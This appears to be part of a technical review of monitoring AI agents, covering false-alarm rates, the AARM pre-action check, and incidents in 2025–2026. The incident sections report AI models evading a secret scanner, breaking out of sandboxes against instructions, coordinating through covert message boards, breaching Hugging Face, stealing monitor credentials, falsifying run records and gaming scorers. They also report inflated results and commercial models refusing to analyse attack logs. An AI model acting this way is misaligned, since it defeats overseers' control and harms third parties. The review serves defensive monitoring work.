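Abbasi and colleagues used AgentDrift's synthetic runs to measure how the rarity of attacks affects false alarms. One simple classifier had an AUROC of 0.879. With its threshold set to catch about 80% of attacks, it raised 12.2 false alarms for every correct one when attacks made up 2% of runs. They calculate that only 0.4% of its alarms would be correct if attacks made up 0.1% of runs.

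The kind of harmless run also affects how many alarms are correct. At the 2% attack rate, 11.7% of the classifier's alarms were correct when all the harmless runs were ordinary. This fell to 3.9% when they were all "hard negatives", harmless runs that are easy to mistake for attacks.

AUROC hides these problems because it averages the detection rate over every false positive rate from 0% to 100%. A firm that needs a false positive rate below 0.01% can use only one ten-thousandth of that range. A detector that caught nothing below 0.01% and everything above it would still have an AUROC of 0.9999.

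Most tests are also too small to show that a detector's false positive rate is low enough. If a detector flags none of n harmless runs, the 95% upper confidence bound on its false positive rate is about 3/n. Advani tested Trajectory Guard on 1,000 harmless runs, so even if it had flagged none of them, its true rate could still have been as high as 0.3%, or 30 false alarms a day at 10,000 runs a day. Showing that the rate is no higher than 0.01% would take about 30,000 harmless runs without a false alarm.

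False alarm rates also depend on what the detector judges, such as log events or tool calls. In Canale's simulation, the tuned correlation rules wrongly flagged about 0.015% of log events, but there were so many events that this produced 62 false alarms a day. Likewise, if 10,000 daily runs contain four tool calls each, a detector that wrongly flags 2% of calls raises 800 false alarms a day.

### Scoring fewer runs

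A firm can raise the share of correct alarms without a better detector by scoring only the runs that could do serious harm. Suppose 5% of runs include an outside email and the harmful run is one of them. The detector then scores 500 runs a day instead of 10,000. At the same error rates, it raises about ten false alarms a day, and nearly 9% of its alarms are correct.

An ordinary SIEM rule can select these runs with little computation. Del Rosario proposes a similar arrangement, where rules pick out risky operations for a language model to examine. The gain may be smaller in practice, because harmless runs with outside emails probably look suspicious more often than other harmless runs. The firm also needs rules for runs that could do harm without an outside email, for example by deleting records.

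Another option is to have a second detector recheck the first one's alarms. If two detectors each flagged 1% of harmless runs and their mistakes were independent, they would both flag only 0.01% of those runs. But two detectors are likely to make mistakes on the same runs. A second check can also dismiss correct alarms, as it did in Anthropic's auto mode.

### Alerting afterwards or halting the agent

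A false positive does the least harm when the alert comes after the run. Canale and Soulis estimate that it takes a few minutes of an analyst's time. Zavrak's detector alerts after the run because it needs the complete run, and Zavrak recommends it for audits and investigations, not for blocking.

In run B, such an alert would come after the stranger received the email. The team could still warn the affected customers and remove the ticket before another run reads it. *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* claims that an attack has already succeeded by the time a SIEM raises an alert, but doesn't measure this. The claim is plausible for a 20-second run but less so for an attack spread over several weeks.

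A monitor can instead score the unfinished run after each step and halt the agent if the score gets too high. This could stop run B after the agent writes the summary but before it sends the email. But false alarms then interrupt legitimate work.

*RESCUE* (2026) calculates whether this tradeoff is worthwhile for robots by weighing the benefit of stopping attempts that would fail against the loss from stopping attempts that would succeed. For one robot-control model, the monitor caught 88% of failures. Halting was worthwhile only if the monitor flagged no more than 1.01% of successful attempts, but it flagged 7.25%, although its threshold was meant to give 5%.

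The break-even point may be more generous in security, where one harmful run can cost far more than wasted time. Let L be the loss that the firm avoids by halting a harmful run, and C the cost of halting a harmless one. Halting is worthwhile on average if:

P(H) × P(A | H) × L > P(not H) × P(A | not H) × C

With one harmful run in 10,000 and the original detector, halting a run after an alarm is worthwhile only if the loss from a harmful run (L) is more than about 210 times the cost of a wrongful halt (C). If each wrongful halt costs $20 in staff time, that threshold is about $4,200. A leak of customer records could easily cost the firm more than that, so it may be rational to act on an alarm that is wrong 99.5% of the time.

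This assumes that people will tolerate the interruptions. Canale and Soulis warn that a detector that interrupts every software build loses its users' trust within a day. If employees then switch the monitor off or use an unmonitored agent, the firm loses the protection.

### AARM: a decision before every action

AARM, the specification Errico published in February 2026, puts a check between the agent and its tools. The check receives the tool, the operation, its arguments and the identities behind the call. It also records the session, including the user's original request if available, earlier actions and their results, and how sensitive the data were.

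The check returns one of five decisions:

| Decision | Effect | Example for the refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Allow | The action goes ahead | The agent reads the refund queue |
| Deny | The action doesn't happen | In the clerk's run, the agent tries to email a stranger |
| Modify | The action goes ahead with different arguments | The software removes customers' names from a summary |
| Step up | The action waits for a person's approval | The manager's run sends the first email to a new auditor |
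| Defer | The action waits for more information | The request mentions "the auditor", but the firm has two |

The system must defer an action if a policy needs information that is missing, or if equally ranked policies conflict. It must also defer any later action that depends on the result. If nobody resolves the uncertainty in time, the system denies the action by default.

One of Errico's example policies denies any email to an outside address after the agent has read personal data. Like the two-state machine for outside emails, this policy would block both run A and run B. To avoid this, the firm could use a different kind of AARM policy, which denies the email by default but permits it, or asks for approval, when the context shows the user wanted it. The manager's request would meet that condition, but the clerk's would not.

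Software still has to work out what the user wanted. Errico suggests measuring the "semantic distance" between the original request r₀ and the current action aₙ, after converting both into embeddings:

d(r₀, aₙ) = 1 − cosine(embed(r₀), embed(aₙ))

A distance near 0 means the two have similar meanings. But in run B, the clerk's request and the harmful email are both about refunds, so the distance could be small. AARM makes this measure optional and sets no threshold for it. Errico leaves open whether software can reliably infer intent.

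AARM also depends on where the firm puts the check. A gateway between the agent and its tools doesn't receive the user's request unless other software passes it on. If an outside vendor hosts the agent, the vendor has to run the firm's check before each action and wait for the result. AARM doesn't replace a SIEM. It recommends exporting its decisions to one, where analysts could see actions the agent attempted but didn't complete.

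Errico describes AARM as a specification, not an implementation, and reports no measurements. It includes tests for products that claim to follow it, such as checking that the system blocks an action that matches a "deny" policy. These tests don't measure how often the policies are right, so a product could pass all of them and still block half of a firm's legitimate work.

### The cost of waiting

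Trajectory Guard takes 32 milliseconds per run, or 161 on an ordinary processor, still well below the 557 to 735 that Advani measured for judge models. These times are for a whole run. If a judge took as long before each of the refund agent's four calls, it would add two to three seconds to a run of about 20 seconds, which seems acceptable for refunds. But if an agent makes 300 calls a minute, one after another, checking each call with the slowest of those judges would slow it to about 64 a minute.

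Errico expects fixed rules to take less than a millisecond and computing semantic distance to add tens to hundreds of milliseconds. Del Rosario proposes targets of 100 to 200 milliseconds for checking only risky steps and less than 500 milliseconds for continuous monitoring. None of these figures are measurements.

Agent runs can lose more time waiting for a person to review an alarm than they lose to the automated checks. If a judge adds three seconds to each of 10,000 daily runs, the total delay is about eight hours a day. If 2% of those runs also wait ten minutes for someone to clear a false alarm, that adds about 33 hours. In this case, halving the false positive rate would save more time than making the judge instantaneous.

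### The missing comparison with a SIEM

Advani, Zavrak and Del Rosario don't compare their detectors with a well-configured SIEM on the same runs. *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* doesn't make this comparison either, and uses the SIEM only as an analogy.

*StepShield* comes closer, because it tested a pattern-based guard alongside its judge. The guard found 86% of harmful runs but flagged 78% of harmless ones, far worse than the judge. A security team would tune a rule that raised so many false alarms, and tuning made a large difference in Canale's simulation. The guard's results are therefore weak evidence of how a tuned SIEM would perform.

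A fair test would let the SIEM use delegation identifiers and a table of approved recipients, and give its operators several weeks of harmless runs for tuning. The testers would set the SIEM and the run-level detector to raise the same number of false alarms, perhaps ten a day, and compare how many harmful runs each found and how soon. The harmful runs would need to include honest mistakes and bad choices by the agent as well as attacks, and come from tasks not used to tune either system.

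The testers should also run the SIEM with a short version of each user's request as added input. Otherwise, if the run-level detector outperformed the SIEM, nobody could tell whether its method was better or it simply had information the SIEM lacked.

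## What monitoring saw in the incidents of 2025 and 2026

Nobody has tested a SIEM against a run-level detector on the same runs, so the nearest evidence comes from real incidents. They are a biased sample, because an incident becomes public only after somebody notices it. Most of the facts come from the companies involved. Three cases have enough detail to check what was logged and what people did about it. Two happened at OpenAI in 2026, and the third was a 2025 espionage campaign that used Anthropic's models.

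### A long-running model inside OpenAI

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 20, 2026) describes an internal model trained to work alone for long periods. A limited group of staff used it under monitoring. In one session, the model found that other systems had submitted successful private solutions to its problem, and it tried to get them from the evaluation's server. A scanner blocked the attempt because it contained a login token. The model then disguised the token so that the scanner no longer detected it.

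OpenAI presents this as a case where each step can look acceptable on its own while the sequence leads to an outcome nobody would have approved. That is true for a check that doesn't take earlier steps into account. But the scanner had already blocked the model once, so a correlation rule that linked a block to a later success on the same server might have caught it. The model also said, both to the user and in its reasoning, that it was getting around the scanner, so anyone who read the session would have known.

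In another session, OpenAI told the model to post its results only to Slack, the chat service the company uses. The task was a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, and the contest's instructions were to post results on GitHub, a public code-sharing site. The model followed the contest's instructions. Earlier models had given up when they were blocked by the sandbox, the closed environment meant to keep them off the internet. This one spent an hour looking for a weakness in the sandbox and then published its method. OpenAI soon withdrew the submission, but other contestants had already copied the method, and six later records cite it.

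No attacker was involved, but the model followed text it found during the task over its user's request, much like the refund agent in run B. Unlike that agent, it had to break through a barrier to do so.

OpenAI doesn't say what first drew attention to either session or how long that took. It paused access to the model because of incidents like these and restored limited access several weeks before the July 20 account.

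### OpenAI's monitor for whole runs

Before restoring access, OpenAI added a monitor that reviews a session while it is running. The monitor checks the entire run so far, not just the latest action, for signs that the model is bypassing a user's constraint or a safety boundary. It can pause the session and alert the user, who examines what happened and may let the model continue if the alarm was false.

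This spares the security team a queue of alerts, but it relies on the judgement of the person who most wants the task finished. The testers in Anthropic's approval study let most dangerous commands through, although people may pay more attention to a session that has stopped with a warning than to one approval request among many.

OpenAI tested the monitor and the other new safeguards by replaying a small set of situations in which the model had previously misbehaved. OpenAI reports that the safeguards caught "considerably more" of the unwanted actions and that those they missed were all low severity. It doesn't give the number of replays, the detection rate or the false positive rate. The replays were also inexact, since the model didn't always try the same action again.

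The "low severity" label is also questionable. In one missed case, the model tried without good reason to access other employees' computing environments, and failed. In another, it issued a command that would have killed every process it had permission to kill, but the command timed out. A security team would probably want alerts for both, because the model's choices were bad even though they had little effect.

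OpenAI says the first version was deliberately conservative and that it has since tuned the monitor to interrupt runs less often. Without a false positive rate, another firm can't tell how many of its own runs such a monitor would stop, or how many of those pauses would be mistakes.

By July 20, OpenAI had observed no serious circumvention since restoring access. That day, its security staff found evidence that other OpenAI agents had broken into another company.

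### What the agents at Hugging Face had permission to do

Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. The agents that attacked it were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can exploit software vulnerabilities. OpenAI's August 2026 technical report on the incident attributes most of the activity to an internal research model trained to be highly persistent, and some of it to GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had switched off some of the models' safeguards to measure their full ability.

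The agents had no direct internet access, but they could fetch software packages through a server called Artifactory. In May, agents in training runs started leaving notes for one another on it. In July, agents in the ExploitGym runs built a new message board there by creating folders with messages in their names. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that building this board took only the minimal permissions needed to install a package. The three work at METR and Redwood Research, which study AI risk, and OpenAI gave them access to its records.

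Other actions got through in different ways:

| How the action succeeded | Examples |
|---|---|
| With permissions that OpenAI had granted | Fetching packages, leaving messages on the package server |
| With valid credentials that nobody had granted to the agents | Using Hugging Face tokens that users had exposed online, and later credentials taken from Hugging Face's own servers |
| Through a software flaw | Reaching the internet from the sandbox, running commands on Hugging Face's servers |

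Only the first row fits the claim that a series of authorized actions can cause harm unnoticed. The third row is ordinary hacking, which security teams already write rules for. The second row is harder to classify because a permission check accepts a stolen credential and the log records "allowed", just as it would for the owner. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, the agents moved between Hugging Face's internal systems mainly by using identities, some of which they forged with a stolen signing key. Monitoring that compares each account's activity with its usual behavior might detect such use.

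The message board also shows a limit of scoring one run at a time. About 1,200 agents, each with its own task, exchanged over 70,000 messages and files within about five days, and about 700 of them joined the attack. One agent handed out work to others, which passed parts of it on. A delegation identifier would have grouped each agent's actions under its own evaluation task, so it would not have shown that the agents were connected through the board. The simplest detector might have been a baseline of normal activity on the package server, since it is unusual for software installation to create thousands of new folders a day.

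Each run still contained plenty of evidence for a monitor that could read the agents' reasoning. Wijk and colleagues found that agents joined the attack even though they recognised that it was outside their task. Most were mainly trying to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it, rather than to get the answers.

### Eight weeks of warnings at OpenAI

OpenAI's own monitoring raised alerts well before the attack. The table gives the main signals from OpenAI's report:

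| Date | What OpenAI noticed | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| About May 26 | A team saw an agent using the message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | Agents went on using the board |
| June 27 | A security tool reported a port sweep, in which software probes many machines for open services | Staff investigated and let the evaluation continue |
| July 5 | Monitoring raised an alert after the package server had failed | Staff found that agents had gained administrator access, took the server offline and revoked the credentials |
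| July 16–17 | Hugging Face announced that it had been attacked | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
| July 19 | A security tool reported unusual identity-related activity | Staff began stopping the evaluations five and a half hours later |
| July 20 | Credentials in the agents' files matched ones that Hugging Face had replaced after the attack | OpenAI concluded that the two incidents were probably connected |

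The June 27 alert is the most instructive. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* describes it as one of several signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. The monitoring tool worked, and the people who answered the alert traced the activity to ExploitGym agents that were using the package server as a message board and a route into the network. But they advised that the run didn't need to be stopped. Two weeks later, agents were reading files on Hugging Face's servers.

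OpenAI doesn't explain the decision, but a plausible reason is that ExploitGym is designed to make agents attack software, so a port sweep during a run can look like expected behaviour. The staff had more context than any SIEM, but they still misjudged whether the activity fitted the purpose of the run, which is the judgement a coherence score is meant to automate.

The response on July 5 was firmer but too narrow. OpenAI closed the flaw that the agents had used and restarted its cyber evaluations on July 7. Within about a day, agents had found another way onto the internet and built a new message board. Staff had come across the earlier board on June 27, but the leaders responsible for incident response didn't know about it or understand its importance at the time. Stopping the run in June might therefore have only delayed the attack, unless somebody had also asked why the agents were cooperating.

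Agents attacking OpenAI's own systems triggered the July 19 alert at 12:03 UTC. This activity played no part in the break-in at Hugging Face. By the time staff began stopping the runs at 17:37, agents had taken full control of a machine in OpenAI's cloud and read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the sensors of the monitoring tool that had raised the alert.

Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, writes that OpenAI learned of the breach only a week after it happened, and blames inadequate monitoring. That criticism fits July 8 to 18, when the report records no internal alert. In May and June, slow or mistaken responses were more of a problem than missing signals. Forlini also notes that OpenAI left out the prompt it gave the agents. Without it, outsiders can't compare the runs with what the agents were asked to do.

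### What Hugging Face's monitoring caught

The agents first read files from a Hugging Face server early on Saturday, July 11, and the last recorded action was on Monday afternoon, after the security team had cut off network access. So the attack on Hugging Face's systems lasted about two and a half days, mostly over a weekend.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits the discovery of the attack to software that uses a language model to sort security alerts. The software separated real signals from routine noise, and "the correlation of those signals" exposed the attack. This is evidence that conventional logs can be enough to detect an attack if a system analyzes them together. But the disclosure doesn't say when the first alert appeared or how many false alerts the software raises in a normal week.

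Hugging Face's technical timeline, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*, published on July 27, 2026, gives a more critical account. According to noze's summary, several security layers, including the SIEM, produced signals during the attack, but nobody raised their priority or connected them in time. The two accounts are compatible if the correlation worked but happened late. Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that this didn't happen reliably before.

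Investigators later recovered about 17,600 actions, 44% of them from July 11 alone, or roughly one every 11 seconds that day. skybrian-links' *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face* quotes passages of the timeline explaining that most of these actions failed and that the successful path was hidden among the failures.

But failed attempts can also reveal an attacker. *Lessons from the Hugging Face breach caused by OpenAI agents*, from the security company Kaspersky, reports that Hugging Face's defences blocked many attempts over several days and that nobody followed up on them. SIEMs often file blocked events as informational, and Kaspersky recommends raising their priority automatically when their number jumps. An ordinary counting rule can do that, but it would not flag run B, where every action succeeded the first time.

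Elastic matches several stages of the attack to rules that its SIEM customers can already switch on, but doesn't claim to cover every stage. It drew up this list after the details were public, so the list is weaker evidence than a record of rules that fired at the time. The list also doesn't show how many other alerts those rules would have raised that weekend.

The logs were also incomplete, which no rule could fix. The reconstruction relied partly on logs from an outside machine that the agents had taken over, and Hugging Face's team obtained those only while fighting the intrusion. Much of the attackers' traffic went through well-known public services, so the destinations didn't look suspicious. The traffic was also encoded, and noze reports that a simple search of the logs found only a quarter of the stolen secrets that investigators recovered by decoding.

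Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with commercial language models, which refused because the logs were full of attack commands. It then switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model running on its own machines, and finished in hours what would usually take days. SANS, a security training organisation, adds that responders had to sort through agents' monologues and test code that resembled malware. A firm that plans to have a language model review its alerts should first check that the model won't refuse to analyse them.

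### Would a better monitor have stopped it?

OpenAI claims that its current monitoring, which reads agents' reasoning as well as their actions, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is plausible, given how openly the agents discussed what they were doing. But OpenAI made the claim after studying the attack, and it did not publish the test behind the claim or a false positive rate. Its earlier monitoring of this kind had focused on staff who used coding agents, not on research runs like ExploitGym.

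The agents also tried to falsify the records of their own runs. Wijk and colleagues found small successful falsifications in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated. In some, the agent ran a different command from the one it appeared to run. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its monitors ultimately receive. Both findings could be true if, for example, a log accurately recorded the command the agent appeared to give. A separate record from the machine that executed the command would help establish what actually ran.

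An alert on July 10 would also have needed a better response than the one on June 27 got. OpenAI now aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of concerning activity. If they can't show within another 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, it expects them to pause the work. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* article describes the pause as automatic, but OpenAI's report says the company is still building the software to end a run when nobody responds. SANS similarly recommends giving every agent a named owner and authorizing somebody in advance to shut it down.

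This rule puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue, which would probably have changed the outcome in June. It also means that any false alarm that takes longer than half an hour to clear stops legitimate research. Whether OpenAI can keep to the rule depends on its false positive rate, which it hasn't published.

### GTG-1002: an attack divided into small tasks

The earliest of the three cases is the closest to the claim in one respect, because the attackers made each request look harmless. Anthropic described it in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025). A group that Anthropic calls GTG-1002, and believes to be sponsored by the Chinese state, used the coding agent Claude Code against about 30 organisations, and a handful of the intrusions succeeded. Anthropic estimates that the AI did 80% to 90% of the tactical work, while people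 chose the targets and approved the main steps.

The operators pretended to work for security firms testing their clients' defences. They split the attack into technical tasks, such as scanning for weaknesses or checking whether a password worked, and gave these to separate instances of Claude. Each task could pass as legitimate on its own.

Whether the activity counted as authorized depended on whose systems were involved. The requests to Anthropic came from working customer accounts and got past the model's safeguards. The targets had authorized none of the activity, though logins with stolen passwords would have looked valid.

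Anthropic detected the activity in mid-September 2025 and says it could do so because the attack was sustained. It investigated for ten days, banned accounts as it identified them, and notified affected organisations and the authorities. It caught a campaign made of harmless-looking tasks, but only after some intrusions had succeeded. Anthropic doesn't say when the campaign began, so readers can't work out how long detection took. It says it later improved its detection, but again published no error rates.

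Request speed may have been a weaker warning sign than early coverage suggested. Anthropic first reported thousands of requests per second, then corrected this the next day to thousands of requests, often several per second. Busy coding agents can work at that pace on legitimate projects. Claude also exaggerated its results and sometimes claimed to have obtained passwords that didn't work, so an investigator couldn't accept its account of a run without checking it.

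Anthropic's report doesn't cover what the targets' monitoring recorded, or whether any target had noticed the intruders before Anthropic contacted it. The targets' SIEMs would have had no access to the prompts or the cover story, but they could have received records of the scans, the logins with stolen passwords and the outgoing data. Security teams wrote correlation rules for these kinds of events long before AI agents.
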